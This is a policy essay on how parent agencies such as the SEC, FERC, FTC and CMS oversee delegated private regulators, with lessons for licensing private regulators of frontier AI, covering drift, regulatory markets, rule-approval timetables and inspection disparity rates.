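# Government Powers over Licensed Private Regulators of AI

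## Private regulators, the agencies above them, and how they drift

Governments often delegate part of an industry's regulation to private bodies. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation, oversees brokerage firms and writes the conduct rules for stockbrokers. Another private corporation inspects the auditors of listed companies, and private accreditors help decide which colleges' students can receive federal aid. These are all delegated regulators, private bodies that write, check or enforce rules for an industry under powers or recognition from the state. The public body that supervises a delegated regulator is its parent agency. FINRA's parent agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets.

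Some delegated regulators are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), whose members or funders are the firms they regulate, usually because the law requires those firms to join. FINRA is an SRO. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Regulation 101* (2021), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, is not an SRO; the SEC appoints its five board members and approves its rules, standards and budget. An industry club without state backing is not an SRO either. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most of the leading AI companies belong, coordinates risk management among its members. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

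Seven pairs of private body and parent agency, six of them American, offer the closest comparisons for AI.

| Private body | Parent agency | Founding law | What the private body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Maloney Act, 1938 | Writes and enforces conduct rules for brokerage firms |
| PCAOB | SEC | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Sets auditing standards; inspects and disciplines auditors of listed companies |
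| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Energy Policy Act, 2005 | Writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid |
| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, 2020 | Writes and enforces racetrack safety and anti-doping rules |
| Hospital accreditors, such as the Joint Commission | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | Medicare law, 1965 | Inspect hospitals, whose accreditation can qualify them for Medicare |
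| College accreditors | Department of Education | Higher Education Act, 1965 | Assess colleges as a condition of federal student aid |
| Legal regulators in England and Wales, such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority | Legal Services Board | Legal Services Act, 2007 | Set and enforce professional rules for lawyers |

The oldest of these arrangements filled a gap in supervision. Trading outside the stock exchanges had become important by the 1930s, and Congress passed the Maloney Act to have brokers' associations police it under the SEC, a system that FINRA's *Our History* calls "cooperative regulation". The PCAOB replaced auditors' self-regulation after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, although the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces doubts about auditors back to the 1965 failure of Westec, an oil and mining company. NERC's standards were voluntary until Congress made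 them binding in response to the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. HISA followed a run of racehorse deaths and a federal doping case, and replaced rules that had varied from state to state.

Convenience mattered more for hospitals, which already sought accreditation from a private commission. By accepting that accreditation, the new Medicare program avoided inspecting every hospital itself. The federal government began relying on college accreditors in 1952, after sham schools had collected veterans' tuition money under the GI Bill, and the 1965 act extended this reliance to student aid in general. In England and Wales, a 2004 review criticized professional bodies that both represented and regulated lawyers, and Parliament responded by putting the Legal Services Board above those bodies.

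### Four forms of drift

Drift is a delegated regulator's gradual departure from its public task, which can be toward leniency, protection of established firms, overreach or inaction. Because drift is a pattern, a single failure, however large, is not enough to show it. For example, FINRA did not catch Bernie Madoff's fraud, but that could have been a mistake.

The most common complaint about FINRA is that it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who has said that its fines are too low and that some of the larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. This is one insider's judgment rather than a measurement, though Bennett was well placed to make it.

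The "odd-eighths" affair is the clearest example of a private regulator protecting established firms. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both owned the Nasdaq market and regulated the dealers on it. Those dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many heavily traded stocks they avoided the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. Two academic economists exposed the pattern in 1994. Thomas recounts that the SEC afterwards required more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

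Private regulators can overreach their legal authority. From 1990 onward, NASD and later its successor, FINRA, claimed the power to sue brokers for unpaid disciplinary fines. In 2011, the federal appeals court in New York held in *Fiero v. FINRA* that the securities laws gave FINRA no such power.

Inaction is harder to document because it leaves little evidence. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but in the first year it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, whose analysis Kahn reports, found at least 13 brokerages that seemed to qualify, based on public information about customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms. SLCG has some interest in finding weak enforcement because it advises law firms in securities litigation. FINRA may also have known things about those 13 brokerages that outsiders did not, but neither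 point easily explains why it labeled none at all.

The four examples seem most useful because they all come from one organization (counting its predecessor) and show that drift has no fixed direction. An agency that worried only about leniency would have had no reason to question the lawsuits over fines.

### One compulsory body, or several that compete

How a private regulator drifts depends a good deal on whether the firms it regulates can go elsewhere.

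A single compulsory body has no competitors. Thomas explains that every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities and has no other association to join instead. The Maloney Act allows several registered associations, but according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, NASD was the only one until 2001, when the National Futures Association registered for a limited purpose. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The PCAOB, NERC and HISA also have no competitors in their fields.

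In some fields, licensed bodies compete, and the firms they regulate choose among them. A hospital can go to the Joint Commission or one of its rivals, and a college can change accreditors. Similarly, a company that wants to list its shares chooses an exchange and, with it, a set of rules. English legal regulators compete less because each mainly covers one branch of the profession, although some law firms can choose their regulator.

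When membership in a single private regulator is compulsory, a firm that dislikes it cannot leave, so the firm has to influence it from the inside, through the board, the committees and staff who may later want a job in the industry. Outsiders rarely see this happening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls one form of this "composition drift." Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, but the public governors' own conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Compulsory membership also removes a check on overreach, because a firm facing an excessive demand cannot switch to another regulator. The parent agency, too, has no second body whose results it could compare with the first, and none that could take over the work. Both the SEC and FINRA know that if the SEC shut FINRA down,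 it would have to find some other way to examine those 3,000 firms.

When private regulators compete, the pressure to be lenient comes from their clients. A regulator that finds more faults or insists on longer tests gives its clients a reason to take their fees to a more lenient one. This pressure exists even if no one has captured the regulator's board. It should also make overreach rarer. Competition lets the parent agency compare regulators and gives it somewhere to send the clients of any regulator it closes, so its threat to withdraw a license is more credible.

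### Regulatory markets

The proposal to regulate AI through competing licensed bodies comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which such a scheme would presumably regulate. They first circulated it at the end of 2019 as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023) is the fuller version, which the law journal *Jurimetrics* published in 2026. They start from the premise that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that when industry bodies write the rules instead, private actors make choices about public values that voters never authorized them to make.

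Under this proposal, government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on the accident rate of self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulator devises the tests and technical requirements. Government audits the results and can suspend a license, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

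If this works as designed, clients cannot choose a regulator for its leniency, because the license fixes how much safety each regulator has to deliver, and regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect some regulators to "skimp on performance to win the business of targets" unless government monitors results and can carry out its threats. Their main cautionary case is the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. They also think competition would help, since rivals have a motive to expose a regulator that cheats, and that government would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies.

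This approach then depends heavily on whether government can measure the outcome. Government can count car accidents, but it cannot usefully count the biological weapons that an AI model has helped someone build, so for that risk Hadfield and Clark rely on a principle instead. A red-teaming company (one that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) would have to give "high confidence" that the model resists state-of-the-art attempts at misuse, and a panel of experts inside the licensing agency would judge whether it had done so. Thomas objects that the panel could verify the testers' results only by developing and running its own tests, which duplicates the work. I think the objection is largely right for rare catastrophes, because several years without one would be almost no evidence of which regulator was lax. Repeating a sample of the tests would take less work than repeating all of them,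 but the government would still need people who can do it, and Hadfield and Clark accept that it would have to hire some.

Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. Thomas guesses that a body for frontier AI might have a dozen members. If four regulators shared those twelve equally and charged equal fees, each would lose a third of its revenue when one client left, which would give every client a lot of leverage over its regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets formally, leaves open whether start-up regulators would last or AI companies would buy them.

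Competition also doesn't prevent influence from the inside. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later proposal that draws on regulatory markets, expects private regulators to recruit some of their experts from the frontier companies, and those recruits may still have a financial stake in their old employers. Its suggested remedies include compulsory divestment and a cap on the share of staff with industry experience. Thomas describes a private-governance design that tries to give client companies a reason to prefer strictness. Companies that join a certified body receive a liability shield, but all of them lose it if one member's safety lapse causes the government to decertify the body, which makes it risky to belong to a lax one. Thomas points out that this incentive is weaker in specialized bodies with only a few members.

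### The five oversight powers

Parent agencies have five main powers for holding either kind of body to its task. Rule approval lets the agency decide whether a rule the private body proposes takes effect. Inspection lets it examine how the body enforces its rules, sometimes by rechecking a firm the body has already checked. Board appointment lets it choose or remove the people who run the body, or set conditions on who may serve. Funding control covers the body's budget and the fees it charges. License withdrawal suspends or ends the body's authority to regulate.

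These powers vary in strength between agencies, and even between private regulators under the same agency. The SEC picks the PCAOB's whole board, while at FINRA it sets rules on the board's makeup, such as the current requirement that a majority of directors be independent of the industry. The powers also address different problems. Approving a regulator's rules, for example, does little about its failure to act. FINRA already had its rule on restricted firms, and only someone who looked at individual brokerages could tell that FINRA was not using it.

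### Where AI stands

No delegated regulator yet oversees frontier AI in the United States. California has the legal basis for several competing ones. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency will designate private auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria and does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Federal-level proposals have leaned toward a single body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on FINRA in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version under the SEC. A draft White House order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards authority without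 government oversight, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. That body would have no parent agency, so it would not be a delegated regulator. Most recently, six companies took the narrower step of agreeing to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

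## Approving, returning and rewriting the private body's rules

FINRA needs the SEC's approval before an ordinary new rule can bind anyone, just as NERC needs FERC's and HISA needs the FTC's. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule takes effect anyway, while at FERC and the FTC a rule has no force without approval. FERC, unlike the SEC and the FTC, cannot change a rule's wording.

### The SEC's timetable

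Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act sets the SEC's procedure for reviewing rule changes proposed by a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The SRO files the text of the proposed change with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC has seven business days to reject a filing that is in the wrong form, or 21 days if it tells the SRO within those seven business days that the filing is unusually long and complex or raises new issues.

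The SEC then publishes the proposal and takes comments. Its main deadlines run from publication, so it could gain time by publishing late. Congress largely prevented this by requiring the SEC to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, within 15 days after an SRO posts notice of its proposal on a public website. If the SEC fails to do so, the deadlines run from the date of the website posting.

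Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the change, disapprove it or open formal proceedings on whether to disapprove it. It can take up to 45 more days if it publishes its reasons or the SRO consents. In formal proceedings, it must tell the SRO which grounds for disapproval it is considering, offer a hearing and decide within 180 days of publication, a deadline it can extend to 240 days. It normally cannot approve a change until 30 days after publication.

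The SEC must approve a rule change if, and only if, it is consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's rules under it, even if the SEC would have written a better one. The SEC still has some discretion, because the Act requires an SRO's rules to protect investors and the public interest, and people can disagree about which rules do.

When the SEC misses its deadline for acting on a proposed rule change, the law treats the change as approved. On November 18, 2025, the SEC gave notice that proposed changes from 14 SROs had been deemed approved during October and November, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges* (2025). The changes covered, among other things, the space that exchanges rent to traders for their computers and the listing of options on commodity trusts. The federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12, which probably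 explains the missed deadlines. These changes were fairly routine, but an important one would have been approved in the same way.

Most SRO filings now avoid this sequence. A change takes effect on filing if the SRO designates it as a fee, a matter of internal administration or an interpretation of an existing rule, and the SEC can add further categories. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change, as it did with an exchange's charges for a data feed (SEC, 2021). If it suspends a change, it must open proceedings. Before 2010 it could cancel such a filing outright. The SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, removed that option and set the 45-day limit. The same release set procedures for disapproving rules that the PCAOB proposes.

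The quick route exists partly because SROs file so many proposed changes. Each filed about 41 on average in 2024, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarizes federal notices. The SEC estimates that one filing takes an SRO about 41 hours and that all the related paperwork takes 92,876 hours a year, which implies at most about 2,300 filings a year. Its staff cannot study that many closely. A count of formal disapprovals would be a poor measure of the SEC's influence, since an SRO that learns of an objection can amend or withdraw its filing before the SEC rules on it.

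Section 19(c) also lets the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO except a clearing agency, even if the SRO has proposed nothing. The SEC must first publish the exact text and its reasons, take written comments, hear oral arguments and explain the facts it relied on. The new text then counts as the SRO's own rule. This procedure is cumbersome for correcting a small mistake, but the power means that FINRA cannot block a rule just by declining to write it.

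### The FTC's power to modify racing rules

Congress set up a similar procedure for horseracing in 2020 but at first did not give the FTC the power to rewrite HISA's rules. HISA sends its proposed rules on matters such as banned substances, track surfaces and penalties to the FTC, which publishes them for comment. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC has 60 days from publication to approve or disapprove a rule. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the 2020 act and with the rules it has already approved, the test it applied to HISA's racetrack safety rule in March 2022. If it disapproves a rule, it has 30 days to recommend changes, and HISA can resubmit the rule with those changes. If the FTC misses its deadline for a decision, the rule is not automatically approved and does not take effect.

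The original act let the FTC make its own rule only as an interim measure, when it had good cause to skip the usual comment period and the rule was necessary to protect horses or the integrity of races and betting. In December 2022, Congress replaced that provision with a power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, a phrase close to the wording of section 19(c). Congress was responding to a federal appeals court's ruling that the act gave a private body the last word on federal law, as the court papers in *OK v. U.S* (2023) recount.

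### FERC's power to order a standard

Congress never gave FERC the power to rewrite NERC's standards. Under section 215(d) of the Federal Power Act, FERC may approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest," which is a broader test than the SEC's or the FTC's. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard, but it must not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition, because power companies have their own interests there.

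If FERC disapproves any part of a standard, it must send the standard back ("remand" it) to NERC for further work. The statute sets no deadline for FERC's decision, and a standard takes effect only if FERC approves it.

FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards, but section 215(d)(5) lets it order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter," and FERC's regulations allow it to attach a deadline. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) examines an old dispute over how specific that matter can be. If FERC could dictate a standard's content, restricting it to approving or remanding standards would mean little, but if it could only name a topic, NERC could submit a weak standard. In practice, FERC has described the problem, often in detail, and let NERC propose an alternative that deals with it equally well.

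| | SEC over FINRA | FTC over HISA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for approval | Consistent with the Exchange Act and SEC rules | Consistent with the racing act and approved rules | Just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory, in the public interest |
| Time to decide | 45 days from publication, extendable to 240 | 60 days from publication | No statutory limit |
| Effect of no decision | Rule takes effect | Rule stays out of force | Standard stays out of force |
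| Power to rewrite | Yes | Yes, since December 2022 | No |
| If the private body proposes nothing | SEC can add a rule | FTC can add a rule | FERC can order NERC to propose a standard |

### Two standards that FERC ordered

An order under section 215(d)(5) can produce a standard quickly. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write one on physical attacks against the grid. It would require owners to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and filed the standard, CIP-014, on May 23, after 77 days. FERC then spent 181 days, more than twice as long, taking comments and reaching a decision. It approved the standard on November 20 in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014).

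FERC objected to one word in the standard. NERC's text covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability," while FERC's order had referred only to instability. NERC said it wanted to keep the focus on facilities whose loss would matter beyond the local area. When FERC first proposed to approve the standard, it worried that the undefined word "widespread" could shrink the list of critical facilities and make the standard impossible to enforce. Since FERC could not strike the word out, it approved the standard as written and gave NERC six months from the rule's effective date to remove the word or propose a fix. Deciding what counts as instability has taken much longer. On September 10, 2026, FERC approved another version, CIP-014-4, which NERC described as ensuring a consistent approach to that question, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter.

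The standards on geomagnetic storms took longer. Particles from the sun can disturb the earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long transmission lines, which can damage transformers and destabilize the grid. In May 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write the standards in two stages. NERC had six months from the date the order took effect to file the first, on operating procedures, and FERC approved it on June 19, 2014, in *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations* (2014). NERC had 18 months to file the second, which required owners to assess their systems and fix the weaknesses. It filed in January 2015, and FERC approved that standard in September 2016, more than three years after the order.

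Even then FERC wanted changes, which it set out in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016). NERC's standard measured each system against a once-in-a-century storm, whose strength NERC had calculated from readings averaged over an area. Because averaging can hide local peaks, FERC ordered NERC not to base the benchmark on averages alone. The standard also lacked deadlines that FERC thought necessary: one year to draw up a repair plan, then two years to finish repairs that needed no new hardware and four years for those that did. FERC gave NERC 18 months to make these changes. FERC had already chosen the deadlines but had to wait for NERC to file them. With a power like section 19(c), FERC could have added the deadlines itself and left the benchmark, which needed more research, to NERC.

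NERC does not deserve most of the blame for the delay. FERC allowed 90 days for CIP-014 but 18 months for the harder standard, which it then spent 20 months reviewing. The science was also unsettled. But an agency with no deadline can spend a long time on a good standard, and nobody has to comply with the duty in the meantime.

### How NERC's industry ballot could block an order

For several years, industry participants could block a standard that FERC had ordered. Teams of industry volunteers draft NERC's standards, and industry participants must approve each one by a two-thirds vote, weighted by sector, before NERC's board can consider it. A little over a third of the vote was therefore enough to stop a standard.

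By 2008, FERC had told NERC to strengthen its standard on equipment ratings, which state how much power a line or transformer can safely carry. Owners would have to identify the component that limited each facility and, for critical facilities, how much more power the facility could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this information served electricity trading and had little to do with reliability. FERC disagreed, because operators can judge risks better when they know the limiting component. Nobody asked for a rehearing, and NERC's drafters wrote the requirement.

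In November 2008, the draft won 70.01 percent of the vote, enough to pass. But some no votes came with reasons, so NERC's rules required a second ballot. In December, support fell to 57.37 percent and the project ended. The next month, NERC approved restarting the work from a draft that left out the requirement FERC had ordered. In its *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010), FERC recounted these events and also pointed out that volunteers could draft a standard that ignored a FERC order and voters could approve it, leaving NERC's board to choose between an inadequate standard and none.

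On March 18, 2010, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a remedy. FERC has more legal power over NERC's procedural rules than over its standards, because section 215(f) lets FERC propose changes to the rules and put them into effect on its own finding, but it let NERC draft the change. NERC and others protested that the change would allow FERC to dictate the content of standards. FERC rejected the protests that September, granted several extensions and approved NERC's remedy a year after the first order, in *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011).

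Section 321 of NERC's rules lets NERC's board get around a failed ballot. The board can order a technical conference and a new vote within 45 days, in which a no vote without written comments counts toward the quorum but not against the draft. If the draft gets 60 percent, the board may adopt it after taking comments. The board can also have a committee, or failing that NERC's management, write the standard, and then file it without a ballot after 45 days of public comment. If the board thinks the resulting standard is unwise, it can still file it and recommend that FERC not put it into effect, so that FERC has a standard to rule on.

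NERC's board expected to use this power rarely, and it went 13 years without doing so. It first used the power in August 2024, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*. A standard on whether solar, wind and battery plants stay connected during grid disturbances had failed several ballots, and FERC's deadline of November 4 was approaching. The standard passed its new ballot, as RTO Insider's *PRC-029-1* records, and FERC (2025) approved it the following summer. The board soon used the power again, according to NERC, after a revised standard on cold weather got only 44.54 percent approval, two points more than in the previous vote. This time it took the route that needs no ballot, to meet a deadline of March 27, 2025.

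It is unclear why the override went unused for 13 years. The ballot may seldom have blocked anything that FERC wanted, or members may have given way because they knew the board could override them. The two later cases show that the override can work when members refuse to give way, but also that it depends on a board willing to act against the companies that vote on its standards.

The override also requires an order from FERC, which gives FERC a reason to order work that NERC has already promised. Sudden changes in data centers' demand had contributed to several grid disturbances, and in March 2026 NERC said it would file its first standards for data centers by the end of the year. In July, FERC ordered NERC to meet that deadline, explaining in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) that it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines."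 If the industry now votes the standards down, NERC's board can use section 321, which it could not have done for a voluntary project. The Troutman Energy Report notes that on October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve the rule changes it needs to register data center owners and operators.

### Rules for models that change every few months

FERC's standards govern equipment that lasts for decades, but AI models do not last nearly as long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Suppose a private AI regulator had proposed a rule because of something GPT-5 could do, and its parent agency, working to the SEC's timetable, had published the proposal on August 7, the day of the model's release. The agency's first deadline would have been September 21, well before the release of GPT-5.1. But if the agency had opened proceedings and used all its extensions,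 it could have taken until early April 2026, by which time OpenAI had released both successors. This timeline excludes the time the private body would have needed to write the rule.

Much of an AI rulebook need not change with each model, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. A duty to test before release whether a model can help with biological weapons applies equally to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The tests go out of date much faster than the duty does. A question set stops being informative once every new model answers it correctly, and people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

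The agency could reserve full approval for thresholds and duties, such as which developers the rules cover, which dangers they must test for and which test results bar a release. Test methods would take effect on filing. Section 19(b) already treats interpretations of existing rules in much the same way, so the approach has a long record.

Its weakness is that a test method can change what a duty requires. In one of FERC's two cases, the word "widespread" appeared in the requirement that told owners how to analyze their own systems, and it could have taken substations off the critical list. In the other, the averaged readings in the storm benchmark looked like a statistical choice, but they helped determine how strong a storm the grid had to withstand. If NERC had been free to file such details with immediate effect, both would have been in force before FERC reviewed them.

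The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and the test method gives expert testers four weeks to get such help out of the model. If the private body cut that to three days, more models would pass even though the wording of the rule had not changed.

The quick route would be safer if it were open only to changes that make testing stricter. The private body could then add a test, or give testers more time, on the day it filed the change, but it would need approval before dropping or weakening a test. Some changes would be hard to classify, especially replacing an old test with a new one. In such cases, developers could run both tests until the agency decided. This would take more time and money, but it would prevent models from being released after passing only an unreviewed test.

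The agency could also hold someone responsible for each filing. The SEC once proposed to let more rule changes take effect immediately if, among other conditions, a senior official of the SRO certified that the filing was accurate and complete. The proposal drew 21 comment letters, many of them opposed to parts of it for widely differing reasons (SEC 2008). Certification would help against careless or misleading filings, but it would help less when the private body had honestly underestimated the effects of its rule change.

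The SEC's power to suspend a rule change after it takes effect would protect the public less well in AI than it does in securities. Whatever the SRO did under the rule before the suspension remains valid, which is reasonable for an exchange fee. But a developer that passed a weakened AI test before the suspension could release its model, and if it published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy), the agency could not recall them. An AI agency would need authority to order a retest of any model that had passed under a suspended method. It should also drop the SEC's 60-day deadline for suspensions, since a flaw in a test may be discovered only after several models have been tested.

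Deemed approval raises a similar problem. It puts useful pressure on a slow agency, whereas under a rule like FERC's, a new safety duty for AI developers would not take effect until the agency acted. But an agency short of technical staff will miss deadlines, and it might miss them most often on complicated proposals. Here too, the default could depend on the direction of the change, so that a stricter rule would take effect if the agency missed its deadline, while a weaker one would have to wait for a decision.

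None of this helps if the private body proposes nothing. The agency therefore needs a power like the one in section 215(d)(5) to order the body to propose a standard, with a short deadline. CIP-014 suggests that 77 days can be enough when the task is clear. The agency also needs assurance that members cannot vote the standard down. In a body of twelve frontier developers with equal votes and a two-thirds rule like NERC's, five could block any standard, including one the government had ordered.

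Quick filing would carry an extra risk where several private regulators compete. A regulator could loosen its tests and sign up its rivals' clients within days, before the agency had read the filing. The case for requiring approval first is therefore stronger in a competitive market than for a single compulsory body, even though the agency would have more filings to read.

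## Inspecting how the private body enforces its rules

To find a failure like FINRA's unused rule on restricted brokerages, a parent agency has to look at enforcement. It can read the private body's files, send its own inspectors to firms that the body has already inspected, or investigate after a scandal.

### Reading the private body's files

The Exchange Act lets SEC staff examine FINRA's records at any time, and the SEC has a team that specializes in this. The team inspects FINRA's programs and regional offices by reading a selection of its reports on brokerages, the working papers behind them, and its disciplinary cases, including those closed without charges. The cases closed without charges are probably the most useful, because a regulator that has become lenient is more likely to drop a case than to lose it. The files also show how FINRA set its fines. An inspector could use them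 to compare each fine with what the firm gained from the misconduct, which would test Brad Bennett's complaint that the fines are too low.

The SEC keeps its reports on these inspections confidential. Outsiders learn about the inspections mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and periodically reviews the SEC's supervision of FINRA.

All of NERC's penalties go to FERC, so FERC does not have to choose which ones to look at. Six regional bodies do most of NERC's enforcement. Once they and NERC have settled on a penalty, NERC files a notice and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after the filing. In the meantime, FERC can review the penalty, even if the company has accepted it, and confirm, change or cancel it. Usually FERC does nothing and the penalty stands. FERC's regulations also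 require NERC to report the investigations it opens and how they end, so FERC learns about the cases that led to no penalty.

Reviewing every small violation in this way took a lot of effort for little benefit. Since 2012, FERC has let NERC list minor violations without imposing a penalty if the company has already fixed them. FERC's staff check a sample of the listed violations.

File review works well for checking the private body's judgment, such as whether a fine was too low or a case was closed too early, but it works badly for violations the body never noticed, since these leave no file. If FINRA labels no brokerage "restricted," the SEC has no decision to review, and an inspector would have to start from outside information about brokerages, as SLCG did. The SEC and FERC partly make up for this by examining firms directly. SEC staff re-examine some brokerages that FINRA has recently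 examined, and since 2016 FERC staff have run their own cybersecurity audits of some power companies.

Inspectors who review a private regulator's files depend on its staff to provide accurate records. In 2008 the director of FINRA's Kansas City office had the minutes of three staff meetings altered hours before the office gave them to SEC inspectors. In its 2011 order against FINRA, the SEC counted this as the third time in eight years that an employee of FINRA or NASD had given it altered or misleading documents, and it required FINRA to hire an outside consultant. Three cases in eight years is not many, but others may have gone undetected.

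### Inspecting the same hospital twice

For decades, Medicare tested its hospital accreditors through validation inspections, which were second inspections of a sample of accredited hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sent state inspectors to each hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. They carried out a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found.

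CMS then compared the two sets of findings. It was interested in "condition-level" deficiencies, which substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or endanger its patients. If the state inspectors found one and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, even as a lesser deficiency, CMS treated it as missed. A single missed deficiency counted the whole inspection against the accreditor. The result was the disparity rate:

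Disparity rate = inspections in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all validation inspections

The latest published figures run only to early 2020. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives a hospital disparity rate of 42 percent for fiscal year 2019, the last full year of these inspections. The rate was 45 percent (18 of 40 inspections) for the five months before CMS suspended the program in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

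The formula divides by all inspections, including those with no serious deficiency to miss. The last column of this table for 2019 divides only by the inspections that found a serious deficiency.

| Type of facility | Validation inspections | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed one | Disparity rate | Missed, as a share of those with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
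| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |

When a home health agency had a serious problem, accreditors missed something in seven cases out of eight, about the same as for hospitals. Their disparity rate was still far lower for home health agencies, because state inspectors found so few serious problems there. CMS attributes this mainly to building and fire safety rules, which account for many of the deficiencies elsewhere and don't apply to care in patients' homes. A government agency that ranked private regulators by disparity rate could therefore end up rewarding the ones with the safest clients.

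GAO found much the same in 2004. It looked at 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and state inspectors had then visited in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had not found such deficiencies in 123 of those 157, or 78 percent.

These high disparity rates somewhat overstate how badly accreditors perform. A single miss counts as a disparity, regardless of what else the accreditor found. In early 2020, the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100 percent across five psychiatric hospital inspections, although in all five it had reported some of the same problems as the state. The calculation also assumes that the state inspectors were right, and it leaves out cases in which the accreditor found a serious deficiency and the state inspectors did not. CMS would need to count those cases to tell whether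 an accreditor is lax or two competent teams disagree.

### Different days, and CMS's answer

Two inspectors who visit on different days may also see different things. In 2024 CMS proposed to keep repeat inspections and add a new kind, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team. Most commenters on the validation program wanted repeat inspections phased out or dropped. They argued that a hospital can change considerably after the accreditor leaves, so a later inspection is weak evidence of how well the accreditor worked. They also cited the burden on hospitals and the shortage of government inspectors.

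The gap between the two inspection dates could explain part of the 42 percent, but probably not most of it. A ward that was fully staffed in April can be short of nurses in May, but buildings rarely develop a serious fire-safety problem within 60 days. In roughly a quarter of the hospital re-inspections of 2019 and early 2020, inspectors found a problem with the physical environment that the accreditor had missed. Hospitals also tend to fix what an inspector has just pointed out, which should make the second inspection cleaner than the first. CMS already allowed for timing to some extent by counting a deficiency only if it was reasonable to conclude that it had been there during the accreditor's visit.

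CMS nevertheless acknowledged the concerns and withdrew repeat inspections altogether in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule published on June 16. From June 2027 it will rely on direct observation, which it considers more accurate and less burdensome for hospitals.

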